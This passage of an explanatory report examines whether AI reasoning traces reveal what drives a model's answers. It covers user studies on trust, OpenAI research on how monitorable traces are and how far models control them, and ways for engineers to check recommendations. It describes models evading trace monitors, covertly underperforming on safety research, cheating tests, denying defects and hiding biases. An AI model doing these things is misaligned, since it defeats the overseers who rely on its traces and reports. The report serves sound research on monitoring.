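Palod and colleagues conclude that traces persuade people to accept answers whether or not they are correct. The table supports only part of this. With the trace, participants accepted more of the correct answers but no more of the wrong ones. The paper also defines a measure of false trust:

- false trust = wrong answers accepted / all answers accepted

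By this measure, participants who saw only the answer did worst, at 47.3%, compared with 41.9% for those who saw the trace. Seeing the trace did not help participants catch wrong answers, but there is no sign here that it made them worse at it.

Arguments for and against reduced the acceptance of wrong answers the most, from 54.2% to 46.9%. With about 100 judgements of wrong answers in each condition, the standard error of that difference is about 7 percentage points, so the drop could easily be due to chance. The main text reports no significance tests.

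Participants also said whether each explanation helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer. They accepted 86.7% of the answers when they found the trace helpful and 35.6% when they did not, but they judged fewer answers correctly when they found it helpful (55.8%, compared with 66.7%). They found DeepSeek V3's one-sided argument helpful most often (83.0% of the time, compared with 56.5% for the trace), although V3 wrote it after R1 had answered and it played no part in producing the answer.

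The researchers expected the whole session to take about 20 minutes, which leaves at most two and a half minutes per problem. Participants probably skimmed the longer traces, as a busy engineer might.

### Why missing steps are hard to notice

That experiment varied whether the answer was right but did not control which errors the reasoning contained. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) planted specific errors in the reasoning. They recruited 800 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Each person saw one picture with a short description of a social situation, a model's step-by-step reasoning about it, and a moral verdict.

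GPT-4V wrote the original explanations on request, so participants read stated reasons rather than a raw trace. The researchers checked that the explanations were sound, then left some unchanged and planted one error in each of the others. To create an omission, they deleted a sentence that the verdict depended on and edited the surrounding text so that it still read smoothly. Participants then said whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error, and rated their agreement and trust from 1 to 7.

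| Reasoning shown | Reported an error | Average trust | Missed the error and gave a high rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 15.5% | 3.23 | Not applicable |
| Step omitted | 39.4% | 2.86 | 27.5% |
| Contradiction added | 69.0% | 2.33 | 14.5% |
| Invented detail added | 66.3% | 2.22 | 13.0% |

The last column counts people who missed the error and rated their agreement or trust at 5 or more. An appendix gives different values for that column, but omissions have the highest value there too.

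Some people reported errors in sound reasoning, so the first column overstates how well people detect errors. An omission raised the share who reported an error by 24 percentage points compared with unaltered reasoning, and the other two errors raised it by 51 to 54 points.

Readers can compare two contradictory statements, and an invented detail can clash with the picture, but an omission leaves no text to check. Park and colleagues also suggest that readers supply the missing premise themselves. People often use arguments with an unstated premise, called enthymemes. For example, "It's raining, so take an umbrella" leaves out that umbrellas keep people dry. Readers who think the missing step is too obvious to state fill it in and accept the conclusion without asking whether the premise holds in this case.

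Case A, where the model checked only stress, shows how this could happen in engineering. A reader may assume that a bar this short will hardly bend, which is often true but wrong here. Experience could help or hurt, because an engineer is more likely to remember that deflection needs its own check but also has more assumptions with which to fill the gap.

The study did not test this explanation directly, and the wording of the question offers another. Someone might notice that a step was missing and still answer that the reasoning contained no "factual or logical error". Tests with a language model as the checker suggest that wording matters:

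| Instruction to the checker | Omissions found | Sound reasoning wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Look for a factual or logical error | 31% | 20% |
| Look for any of three defined errors, including omission | 79% | 20% |
| Look especially for a missing premise | 90% | 50% |

People might also find more omissions if someone told them what to look for, but the researchers did not try the other instructions on participants.

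Participants flagged 48% of omissions when the verdict was wrong according to the benchmark, and 31% when it was right. But they also flagged 27% of the sound explanations that came with a wrong verdict, and 4% of those that came with a right one. Subtracting these false alarm rates leaves 21 percentage points for wrong verdicts and 27 for right ones. Disagreeing with the verdict seems to have made people more suspicious in general without making them better at finding omissions. A recommendation that looks about right, as the 20 × 45 mm bar does, would arouse little suspicion.

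Confident phrases such as "without doubt" had a smaller effect. Across all the explanations, 40.5% of participants reported an error when the wording was confident, 47.0% when it was neutral and 50.4% when it was hedged. Average trust was about the same for all three wordings.

### The layouts people prefer

Software makers can also change the layout of the reasoning. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, tested six formats on 50 participants recruited in university classes. GPT-5 wrote the steps in response to different prompts, so this study too concerns visible output. The problems covered arithmetic, general knowledge and logic. The researchers planted a wrong calculation or a false premise in some versions and asked participants which step contained the error.

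| Format | Preferred overall | Located the planted error | Reported an error in correct reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 6% | 60.0% | 12.5% |
| Plain step-by-step | 22% | 95.5% | 7.7% |
| Most common answer from several attempts | 0% | 73.2% | 12.5% |
| Plan, then solution | 26% | 57.1% | 19.2% |
| Ordered subproblems | 22% | 90.5% | 20.8% |
| Reusable template | 14% | 52.2% | 17.4% |

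More participants preferred the plan followed by a solution than any other format, but they located only 57.1% of the errors in it. Plain steps did best on both measures of error checking. Participants also gave plain steps the highest ratings for how much they would rely on the reasoning (4.04 out of 5) and how easy it was to understand (4.12).

The exact order of the formats is uncertain because each received at most 50 responses on this task, split between correct and altered versions. Participants also saw the same problem in all six formats, so they could find an error by comparing an altered version with a correct one, which someone with a single reply can't do. Since the researchers planted no omissions, the results don't show which format makes a missing step easiest to notice. A plan that includes "check stress" and "check deflection" might make a skipped check easier to notice,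 if the model lists both.

### Would engineers notice more?

None of these three experiments tested practising engineers. Unlike the participants, engineers know which checks a task normally requires, can redo a calculation, and may be answerable for the result. The exam study deliberately recruited people who could not verify the answers, so its results are more relevant to an engineer working outside their field, such as a mechanical engineer reading advice about soil, than to one checking a simple bar.

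Participants in that study who said they already knew the answer to a problem made 80.0% of their judgements correctly when they saw only R1's answer, and 63.6% when they also saw its trace. This group must have been small, given how the researchers recruited, so the difference may be due to chance. It is consistent with the vetting of EngTrace, where engineers who had first solved an example by hand caught every planted defect, though they also knew that their job was to look for defects. An engineer reading a plausible reply at work has probably not solved the problem first and may not be looking for defects.

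Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, analysed ordinary conversations with commercial assistants, including 368,644 exchanges in which the user responded to a claim or recommendation that could be checked. A language model classified the user's next message. In 28.7% of cases, the user visibly questioned the reply by asking for support or confirmation, or by disputing the answer. In the rest, the user carried on. Replies often appealed to research, reports or experts (31.9%), but only 1.33% contained a web address the user could follow.

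In conversations about technical help, uncertainty expressed in the reply was associated more with users asking for confirmation than with users correcting the reply. The records do not show which users were engineers, and they include only what people typed. Someone who recalculated the bar in a spreadsheet, found that it passed and moved on to the next question would count as having accepted the answer without checking it.

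## Why do traces leave things out, and can training change that?

Suppose the raw trace for the beam task goes from the stress calculation to the 20 × 50 mm bar without mentioning deflection. The model may have skipped the deflection check, or done it inside the network without writing it down. Readers easily miss such gaps, so it matters what causes them and whether training can close them.

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) provides the broadest evidence on causes. It examines how pretraining, architecture, reinforcement learning and model-generated training data affect monitorability, which is how well an observer can predict a property of the model's behaviour from its trace. The researchers used two stand-ins for monitorability: how well a model reasons without a trace, and how well it can control what its trace contains.

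### How OpenAI measures monitorability

A year earlier, OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) had introduced 13 direct tests of monitorability. In each, a monitor model reads what another model wrote and tries to predict something about that model's behaviour. The last column shows a possible version of each kind of test for the beam.

| Kind of test | What the monitor has to work out | Beam version |
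|---|---|---|
| Intervention | Why behaviour changed after the researchers altered the input | Did the stock list change the choice of bar? |
| Process | Which of a few valid solution routes the model took | Did it size the bar by stress or by deflection? |
| Outcome property | Whether the output has a property the researchers can measure | Does the recommended bar break a limit? |

OpenAI scores monitors with a measure called g-mean²:

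- g-mean² = (share of cases with the property that the monitor flags) × (share of cases without it that the monitor leaves alone)

A monitor that catches 80% of the bars that break a limit and wrongly flags 10% of the others scores 0.80 × 0.90 = 0.72. One that flags every bar scores 1 × 0 = 0. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) released most of the test data in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, along with a filter that makes the intervention tests less sensitive to cases dominated by chance.

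In almost every setting, monitors did much better when they read the raw trace than when they saw only the model's actions and final output. Models that reasoned for longer also tended to be easier to monitor. Anthropic had found the opposite in its cue tests, where traces that omitted a cue were longer than those that mentioned it. Both results can be true because OpenAI varied how much reasoning the models did, while Anthropic compared traces for different questions, and a hard question could cause both a longer trace and an omission.

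Monitorability was very low on one test of whether a model's trace shows it trying to agree with the user. If an engineer mentions a senior colleague's preference, the trace may likewise not show whether that preference influenced the advice.

OpenAI also tried asking models follow-up questions, such as whether they had used a hint in a meaningful way. This helped the monitor more when it had the trace behind the follow-up answer than when it had only the answer, which is all that users of OpenAI's hosted models get. OpenAI calls these results preliminary.

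### Steps the model can do without writing

A model has to write a step down only if it cannot do the step inside the network. The November 2026 study found that models reason better without a trace when the base model, meaning the model after pretraining on text and before further training, has a lower perplexity. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next token. If p is the probability it gave to each token that actually came next:

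- perplexity = exp(−average of ln p)

A model that gives every correct token a probability of 50% has a perplexity of 2. At 80%, the perplexity is 1.25. OpenAI tracks the logarithm of perplexity. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, it was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and has since fallen below 0.8.

OpenAI's earlier work explains why larger models might write less. They do more computation for each token, so more of their reasoning can happen between words. To test this, OpenAI trained models across a hundredfold range of pretraining compute and gave each the same reinforcement learning. A smaller model that reasoned at length could nearly match a larger one that reasoned briefly, and it was easier to monitor. OpenAI calls the extra computation and slight loss of capability a "monitorability tax". It trained each model only once, and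 one was well off the trend.

ITHome's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* reports that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, has accepted that stronger base models can reason more without showing it in the trace. He conceded this while disputing OpenAI's proposal to use pretraining loss as a safety limit, which makes the concession somewhat more credible. It also fits the finding that models often settle on an answer well before they stop writing.

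Some changes to a model's architecture have the same effect as better pretraining. A standard transformer passes each token through its layers once. A looped transformer, also called a recurrent-depth transformer, runs a block of layers several times before it produces the next token. *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning* (Raschka, 2026) explains this design for general readers. A model that can complete the beam's stress calculation in one pass does not need to write M = 1,000 N·m as an intermediate step.

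Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) relays a press report that GPT-6 Astra uses recurrent depth. Even if the report is right, it doesn't show that recurrent depth changed Astra's traces, because OpenAI also changed the model's pretraining data and reinforcement learning.

In engineering advice, traces probably have gaps more often because the model calculated something without writing it down than because it deliberately concealed something. Routine steps are the easiest for a capable model to do without writing them down, and they include checks that a reviewer would want to see.

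### Control over the trace

OpenAI's other stand-in is controllability, which is how well a model can shape its trace on request. *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good*, from OpenAI, describes a test with over 13,000 tasks. Each task combines an ordinary benchmark problem with an instruction about the trace, such as "use only lowercase letters". A model that can't follow such an instruction probably can't hide its reasoning either.

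The 13 models in that study complied between 0.1% and 15.4% of the time. Larger models had somewhat more control. Longer reasoning reduced control, and so did reinforcement learning on mathematics, which cut one small open model's score by more than a factor of ten.

The November study reached a different conclusion, finding that reinforcement learning can increase controllability. What the models practised during training probably explains this conflict better than trace length does, although a longer trace has more places to break an instruction. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) uses an estimate from the earlier research that compliance is roughly proportional to L^(−0.368), where L is trace length. By that estimate, a trace ten times as long would comply about 43% as often, and traces would have to become about 500 times as long for length alone to produce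 a tenfold drop.

Experiments by METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, support this. METR fine-tuned open models on examples of reasoning that followed instructions, then tested them on a separate set of tasks from OpenAI. The models became meaningfully better at following instructions about their traces. Similar examples in training data might explain why OpenAI found that training on model-generated data can also increase models' control over their traces.

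The two stand-ins are related. According to *Reasoning Models Struggle to Control Their Chains of Thought*, models had slightly more control over their traces on easy tasks, probably because they could solve those tasks without the trace and so could write it more freely.

OpenAI calls both measures "imperfect proxies" for monitorability. They measure what a model can do, whereas monitorability depends on what it usually does. A model that could size the beam without a trace may still write out every step. Inc. Russia reports that in some of OpenAI's tests, models with more control over their traces were no better at avoiding detection. Other training pressures can also make a trace less informative, even when the model has little control over it. OpenAI nevertheless concludes from the two measures together that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor through their traces.

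### Rewards for answers and for brevity

Reinforcement learning usually rewards a model for its final answer. Anwar and colleagues compare the trace to the numerical representations inside the network, because the model learns to write whatever helps it reach a high-reward output. A monitor uses the same text for a different purpose. If the model started from a width of 20 mm out of habit, saying so would help a reviewer but would not improve the answer.

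Rewarding only answers does not necessarily make traces worse. In two of OpenAI's largest training runs, monitorability rose at first and then changed little. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) found that reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers can raise monitorability. The gain was negligible when the training problems were too hard, and longer contexts during training could weaken it. In Anthropic's outcome-based training, acknowledgement of cues also rose early and then levelled off. Rewarding answers may therefore improve the trace only as far as a better trace improves the answers.

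Pressure for short traces is more clearly harmful. Anwar and colleagues trained gpt-oss-120b to write less by rewarding correct answers and penalising length. The penalty applied only when all eight responses to a question were correct, and only to those longer than the median:

- reward = 1 − (length − median length) / (longest length − median length)

If the median is 600 tokens and the longest response is 1,000, a response of 800 tokens receives 1 − 200 / 400 = 0.5.

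After 200 training steps, the median trace on a set of science questions shrank from 681 tokens to 230. The researchers had another language model rate the traces from 0 to 4 for legibility (L), or how easily a person could follow them, and for coverage (C), or how much of the reasoning behind the output they contained. The monitorability score was √(L × C), so a perfectly legible trace with a coverage of 3 would score 3.46. On GPQA-Diamond, the hardest subset of these questions, the average monitorability score fell from 3.79 to 3.48.

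That is a fairly small loss for traces a third as long. But accuracy on competition mathematics fell from 77.9% to 58.8%, so some of the missing text had probably helped the model as well as readers. The ratings may also understate the loss, because a judge cannot notice a missing influence when its omission leaves no visible gap. This kind of coverage also differs from dependency coverage, since a trace that checks only stress can still score well.

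### GPT-6 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The difference was large enough for OpenAI to warn that models of this class could evade its trace monitors under adversarial conditions. Most of the evidence came from adversarial tests, in which researchers instructed the model to avoid detection. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports tests under ordinary conditions separately.

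The increase in controllability was especially large. In traces of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra followed instructions about its trace 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for Sol and 1.7% for GPT-5.5 Thinking, according to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’*. Because the traces were of similar length, length can't account for the difference. Citing the system card for a newer version, GPT-6.2 Astra, thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that this version was even harder to monitor in some tests.

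An engineer asking for a bar size is not asking the model to hide anything, so these results are weak evidence of how often an ordinary trace omits something. Evidence from ordinary work is more relevant. OpenAI's researchers noticed that Astra sometimes did less than it could on safety research tasks, such as by abandoning solutions that worked. In a passage that thezvi quotes in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, they say that most of these traces contained no obvious decision to underperform. One of the researchers said they had no evidence that the model was doing this strategically. Those traces still left out why the work was worse, an omission that would matter in technical advice.

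Astra broke safety and security restrictions less often overall than Sol in OpenAI's tests, so a model can behave better even as its traces become less informative.

### Rewarding informative traces

Developers could reward traces that help a monitor, but this can teach a model to satisfy that monitor while still behaving badly. OpenAI has committed not to put direct optimisation pressure on the traces of its frontier models. Anwar and colleagues proposed a reward based on mutual information, the measure of shared information that Jia and colleagues applied to traces. This reward needs neither a monitor nor labels for good or bad behaviour.

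Call the prompt P, the trace C and the output O. The aim is to increase I(O; C | P), the amount a trace reveals about the output beyond what the prompt already reveals. Training works as follows:

1. The model answers the same prompt several times, which gives n pairs of a trace and an output.
2. For each output, the researchers calculate how likely the model would be to write it after its own trace, and after each of the other traces.
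3. A trace earns a higher reward if it makes its own output more likely than the average trace does.
4. The best quarter of traces all receive the same capped reward, so training concentrates on the least informative ones.
5. A penalty discourages the model from changing what it writes after a given trace.

The reward in step 3 is:

- r = (1 / output length) × ln(probability of the output after its own trace / average probability after all n traces)

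Suppose a model answers the beam task four times, and one reply recommends the 20 × 50 mm bar. That reply has a probability of 0.9 after its own trace and 0.1 after each of the other three. Its average probability is (0.9 + 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.1) / 4 = 0.3, so if the reply counts as one token, the reward is ln(0.9 / 0.3) = 1.10. A vague trace that could lead to any of the replies would get a reward of about zero.

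Without the penalty in step 5, a model could begin every trace for one bar with "First" and every trace for another with "Now". The opening word would then identify the output, but a human reader would learn nothing from it. The researchers use χ² divergence to measure how far the model's outputs after a given trace have moved from those of the original model. They apply the reward only to the trace and the penalty only to the output.

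### Results on three degraded models

Anwar and colleagues tested the method on three models whose traces had become less informative through earlier training. The first was the compressed version of gpt-oss-120b. The second was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a chat model. Researchers had trained it to write reasoning and code, with a monitor's verdict affecting its reward, and it learned to pass the tests it could see without solving the problem. The third was a version of gpt-oss-120b trained on synthetic documents about concealing product defects and about monitoring.

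| Degraded model | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compressed | Lost monitorability regained (GPQA-Diamond) | 0% | 56.3% |
| Trained under a monitor | Cheating solutions the monitor caught | 1.4% | 37.4% |
| Trained under a monitor | Other solutions wrongly flagged | 2.9% | 3.9% |
| Trained under a monitor | Solutions that cheated | 86.3% | 26.6% |
| Trained on documents | Deceptive replies the monitor caught | 39.5% | 93.1% |
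| Trained on documents | Replies that denied a real defect | 55.6% | 24.5% |

The compressed model kept 80.2% of its token savings. It recovered less of its loss on other questions, with 42.4% on a broad knowledge test and 23.6% on competition mathematics. However, an appendix gives the recovered model a score of 3.465 on GPQA-Diamond, slightly below the 3.480 that the main text gives for the model before recovery. The appendix scores are lower throughout, so the researchers may have scored the two sets differently.

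In the coding experiment, the monitor still missed more than 60% of the cheating. Without the penalty in step 5, it caught 54.5%, but it also wrongly flagged 20.1% of the other solutions, and the model solved fewer problems correctly.

Much of the improvement there came from the model behaving differently, rather than describing the same behaviour more fully. When the researchers gave the original degraded model traces written by the recovered one, it wrote correct code 47.6% of the time, compared with 12.0% when it used its own traces. The recovered model managed 48.2%, so nearly all of the gain came from the traces, which now set out reasoning that led to honest solutions. This makes the code better, but someone hoping to learn why a model favours a certain bar may instead get a model that favours a different one.

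The method also had some effect on models without this damage. On three sets of harmful requests, two monitors became better at predicting from part of a trace whether the model would respond safely. Their balanced accuracy, the average of their accuracy on safe and unsafe responses, rose by 3.3 to 10.8 percentage points.

The researchers used Du and colleagues' stop-and-resample method to test whether the written steps had more influence on the answer. With the looser of two penalty settings, the share of gpt-oss-120b's traces containing at least one influential passage rose from 41.9% to 45.5%. But the uncertainty ranges overlap widely, and the average trace had grown from 71 sentences to 115, which gave it more chances to contain an influential passage.

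All three damaged models came from deliberate experiments. Anwar and colleagues acknowledge that the method may not work on failures that arise naturally in stronger models, and that later training could undo the gains.

### What an informative trace can still omit

According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), monitors should detect mistakes as well as unsafe behaviour. A monitor may need only one sentence stating the model's intention to detect cheating. But if a beam sags too far and the trace covers only stress, the monitor has to know that the brief limits deflection and notice that the check is missing. A model could reveal every attempt to cheat in its trace and still omit the deflection limit.

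The mutual-information reward has the same weakness. Suppose the model answers the beam task four times and checks only stress each time. Two traces recommend the 20 × 45 mm bar, and two add extra margin and recommend the 20 × 50 mm bar. Each trace predicts its own recommendation well, so all four get a high reward, although none mentions deflection and two of the recommended bars fail. The reward only compares the model's attempts with one another, so it can't detect a limit that all of them omit.

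It may also fail to reveal the influence of the stock list in Case B. If the list leads all four attempts to the 20 × 50 mm bar, that reply might have a probability of 0.95 after every trace. The reward is then ln(0.95 / 0.95) = 0 whether or not a trace mentions the list, because the prompt already determines the answer. The information-flow training of Jia and colleagues suits this case better because it targets the direct route from prompt to answer.

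## How can an engineer test a recommendation against its stated reasons?

Engineers can check whether a model's recommendation is right and whether the reasons the model gives are the ones that led to it. Neither check requires retraining the model, which most engineers cannot do.

A recommendation can pass the first check even when nobody knows the answer to the second. In Case B, where a stock list influenced the choice, the 20 × 50 mm bar would meet both limits even if the model had picked it at random. Passing the first check is usually enough for a single bar that will be mounted on a wall the same afternoon.

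The model's own reasons matter when someone will reuse the advice in different conditions. Suppose a firm turns the bar prompt into a script that pastes in each workshop's stock list, and uses it for 200 identical brackets at several workshops. Every bracket should get the same bar if the two checks and a stable preference decide the choice, but if the stock list decides it, the bars will differ between workshops and the replies may not explain why.

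### Rerunning the question without the stock list

To find out whether the stock list affects the recommendation, the engineer can remove that line from the prompt and ask again. One rerun proves little because answers vary even when the prompt stays the same. This invented example therefore uses 20 runs with the line and 20 without it, each in a new conversation.

| Prompt | Runs | Runs that choose the 20 × 50 mm bar |
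|---|---|---|
| With the stock-list line | 20 | 17 (85%) |
| Without it | 20 | 5 (25%) |

The effect of the line is the difference between the two shares:

- difference = 0.85 − 0.25 = 0.60, or 60 percentage points
- standard error = √(0.85 × 0.15 / 20 + 0.25 × 0.75 / 20) = 0.1255
- rough 95% interval = 0.60 ± 1.96 × 0.1255, or about 35 to 85 percentage points

The interval is rough because the formula relies on the central limit theorem, which works best with large samples. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova argue in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) that such intervals are usually much too narrow for small evaluations, and they advise against using them with fewer than a few hundred data points. Newcombe's method, which works better for small samples, gives about 30 to 77 points here, which still means the line has a large effect.

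Without the line, about 5 runs in 20 choose this bar, so the line accounts for roughly 17 − 5 = 12 of the 17 choices made with it. If only 4 of the 17 traces mention the stock list, then at most 4 of those 12 choices, or about a third, came with a disclosure. The true share could be lower, because some of the 4 mentions may come from runs that would have chosen the bar anyway, and a mention may not give the list as a reason. The 12 is also an estimate. An interval of 35 to 85 points means 7 to 17 choices, so the upper limit on disclosure ranges from 57% to 24%.

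With a hosted model, the engineer can count mentions only in the reasoning summary or the reply. A low count shows that this text leaves out the list, but the raw trace might still include it.

When comparing runs with and without the line, the engineer should alternate between them in case the provider changes the model partway through. They should also try replacing the line with one stating that the 15 × 60 mm bar is on the shelf. If the recommendation switches to that bar, the model is responding to the line's content and not just to the longer prompt.

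### The same test across many cases

Running one prompt twenty times shows only how the model responds to that prompt. To learn whether a factor matters in general, Arcuschin and colleagues changed it in hundreds or thousands of cases and compared the model's decisions with and without the change in each case. Only the cases where the decision flips are informative, and McNemar's test checks whether they flip one way more often than chance would explain.

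In another invented example, an engineer tries 40 different beam briefs with and without a stock list. The recommended bar changes in 14 of them, 12 towards the stocked bar and 2 away from it. If the list had no effect, each change would be equally likely to go in either direction, and a split at least this uneven would occur about 1.3% of the time.

The researchers then read the traces from the flipped cases. They called an influence unverbalised if the model cited it as a justification in no more than 30% of those cases. Repeating the fact did not count as citing it, but dismissing it as "not a factor" did.

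One of their tests added a sentence about religion to loan applications. Across 2,500 applications, Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, and it cited religion in only 12.4% of the cases where the decision changed. For two applications with identical finances, the model treated the debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable concern in one and as outweighed by good credit in the other. An engineer could see something similar if a model called a deflection of 2.4 mm "comfortably within the limit" for one brand of bar and "too close to the limit" for another. Twenty runs with each brand would be far too few to detect an effect of 3.7 points.

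These tests cover only the factors that someone thinks to vary. Arcuschin and colleagues had a language model propose the factors, which widens the search, but the search is still limited to factors the input suggests.

### Changing a limit in the brief

The engineer can also test the reasons the model did give. If the trace presents the two checks as decisive, changing the limit in one of them should change the recommendation in the way the mechanics requires.

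| Change to the brief | What the mechanics requires | Result that counts against the stated checks |
|---|---|---|
| Deflection limit from 2.5 to 1.5 mm | The 20 × 50 mm bar now fails at 1.90 mm, and the 15 × 60 mm bar passes at 1.47 mm | The model keeps the 20 × 50 mm bar |
| Allowable stress from 150 to 200 MPa | The 20 × 45 mm bar still fails, because it sinks 2.61 mm | The model moves to the 20 × 45 mm bar |
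| Deflection limit from 2.5 to 3.0 mm | The 20 × 45 mm bar now passes, and so does the 20 × 50 mm bar | None, since either bar is acceptable |

Raising the allowable stress is a useful test because the recommended bar size should not change. A model that checks only stress would recommend a smaller bar.

An engineer can also tighten the deflection limit so that the 20 × 50 mm bar fails, while keeping that bar on the stock list. If the model switches to a stiffer bar, the list probably affects only its choice among bars that pass. If the model still recommends the 20 × 50 mm bar, the list can override a check, which is much more serious.

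A model that passes these tests responds correctly to the limits, which is what someone reusing the advice most needs to know. The tests do not show that the model used the lines in its trace to reach its answer, because it could have done the deflection check internally and written those lines afterwards.

### Checking a structure with outside software

An engineer can check the recommendation itself from the design alone, without any other text from the model. Luo, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Verification-driven closed-loop multi-agent large language model framework for code-compliant structural design*, automated this check for beams, trusses and frames. A language model proposes the dimensions and materials. Finite-element software, which calculates how a structure responds to its loads, then finds the stresses and deflections, and another program compares them with limits from building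 codes. For a cantilever, the deflection limit is the length divided by 200, or 2.5 mm for the 0.5 m bar in the beam example, so the program would reject the bar in Case A.

When a design breaks a limit, the system gives the model the name of the limit, the amount by which the design broke it, and the direction in which to change the design. The model can try up to ten times. Once the design passes, the system runs another loop to look for improvements, such as in safety and economy.

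Luo and colleagues tested the system on 44 cases, with DeepSeek V4 as the language model.

| Structure | Designs that met the limits without feedback | With feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Simply supported beam | 100% | 100% |
| Cantilever beam | 100% | 100% |
| Continuous beam | 55.6% | 100% |
| Truss | 0% | 100% |
| Frame | 0% | 93.3% |
| All cases | 56.8% | 98.6% |

A single prompt, one agent with all the tools, and a team of five agents without the feedback loops all scored 56.8%, so neither extra agents nor access to tools explains the gain. With feedback, the designs also used about 5.8% less material. Replacing DeepSeek V4 with Claude Sonnet 4.6 made no detectable difference, but that comparison covered only five cases.

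About six of the 440 runs with feedback still failed, all of them on frames. The system can resize the members of a frame but cannot rearrange them, so it could not repair a poor layout. It marked these designs as failed and listed the remaining violations for an engineer.

The same program guides the repairs and grades the results, so 98.6% is the share of designs that pass its checks. The program would not check a requirement that nobody had coded. The system also shows the user a drawing of the supports and loads before the analysis, so they can catch a misread brief. The experiments used scripted responses at that stage, so they do not measure how often a person would spot a mistake.

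Asking the model to check its own design is a weaker alternative. Luo and colleagues chose outside software partly because earlier research found that models are unreliable at correcting their reasoning without external feedback and sometimes replace a right answer with a wrong one.

### Checking whether the stated claims support the answer

The structural system ignores the model's reasons. Sistla, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Verified Code Reasoning by LLMs*, instead tested whether an agent's reasons were enough to establish its answer. The agent answers a question about software and explains itself in messages between tool calls and in its final response. A language model translates this explanation into formal facts, such as "this variable has no value at line 375" and "its value reaches line 2538". A logic program then works out whether the conclusion follows. A full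 check would have two parts:

- the actual code ⇒ the agent's claims
- the agent's claims ⇒ the condition the user wants to establish

The researchers built only the part that checks whether the claims support the condition. In Case A, the claims would include a stress of 148 MPa, and the condition would be that the bar meets both limits. None of the claims covers deflection, so the check would fail, as it should. But if the model had invented a deflection of 2.4 mm, the claims would support the condition and the check would pass.

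In one experiment, the agent explained 20 real memory bugs five times each, and a human expert judged 88 of the 100 explanations valid. The logic program confirmed 18 of those 88. When the researchers extracted the facts five times and pooled them, it confirmed 36, including at least one for 13 of the 20 bugs. It confirmed none of the 12 invalid explanations. Confirmation was therefore informative in this experiment, but failure to confirm was not, because most valid explanations also went unconfirmed.

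In another experiment, the agent judged whether 20 pairs of code fragments behaved identically. It reasoned incorrectly about eight pairs, and the logic program caught six of these errors. In one of those six, the agent assumed from the names that the function "has_value" must be the opposite of "IsEmpty". It continued to treat the two fragments as equivalent even when it had the functions' definitions. The logic program caught the error because it treats functions with different names as different.

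The same caution led it to reject three correct answers, including one about a routine rewrite of a "switch" statement as a series of "if" statements. It missed the other two errors because the agent had not retrieved all the relevant code. An error in an engineer's calculation could go unnoticed in the same way if the model never opened the drawing that shows the bracket.

### Taking the reasons from a solver

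If a constraint solver makes the recommendation, it can also supply reasons that really do rule out the alternatives. Lera-Leri, Bistaffa and colleagues (2026), in *Constraint Reasoning and Large Language Models Join Forces*, used this approach to answer questions about degree plans and project schedules. It works as follows:

1. The solver finds the best plan.
2. A user asks why the plan does not include some alternative.
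3. The system adds the alternative as a constraint and requires the new plan to be at least as good as the original.
4. If no such plan exists, the solver finds a set of constraints that conflict, with none to spare. Removing any one of them would resolve the conflict within that set.
5. The system links the constraints that affect the same decisions, and a language model describes them in plain words.

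For example, a student asks why Programming Fundamentals is not in semester 4 of a six-semester degree. The student must take an operating systems course that runs only in autumn. That course requires one of two spring-only courses, both of which require Programming Fundamentals. Taking Programming Fundamentals in semester 4, a spring semester, would push the operating systems course past the end of the degree.

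GPT-4o's explanations were more complete when it had the links between constraints. For degree plans, the explanations included 84% of the solver's reasons with the links and 64% with only a list of the same constraints. For project schedules, the figures were 85% and 69%. The links made little difference when there were fewer than five reasons. Even with the links, the explanations omitted about a sixth of the reasons, so an engineer should keep the solver's list.

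The solver can also show when there is no reason to prefer the recommended plan over an alternative. The student could have taken Programming Fundamentals in semester 3 with an equally good result. When the researchers gave GPT-4o only the plan and the course data and asked why the course was not in semester 3, it generated a false explanation that the move would break the prerequisites of courses placed earlier in the plan. The solver found no conflict, so the full system would report that the alternative was just as good.

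Case B has the same structure. If the two limits are the only constraints, a solver would accept the 15 × 60 mm bar as well as the 20 × 50 mm one. An honest answer to "why not that one?" is that the brief gives no reason to prefer either. If someone adds a preference for the lightest bar, the solver would rank the 15 × 60 mm bar above the other.

The approach works only for problems that someone can write as constraints, and it explains the solver's choice, not one that a language model made alone. The solver also reports only one conflict when there may be several separate ones, so removing the stated obstacle may not make the alternative possible. The researchers have not yet tested the explanations on users.

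### Which evidence leads to a useful explanation?

An engineer who asks a model for a diagnosis can often choose what evidence to give it. Porbeck, Adriano and Giese (2026), in *From Program Slices to Causal Clarity*, tested how this choice affects explanations of software failures. They used 12 bugs and 93 combinations of evidence, including the code, the failing test, the error message and the docstring (a short description of what a function does). Three models explained each failure in their replies, and the researchers scored the explanations on six yes-or-no criteria, such as whether they identified the problem and whether they set out a clear causal chain.

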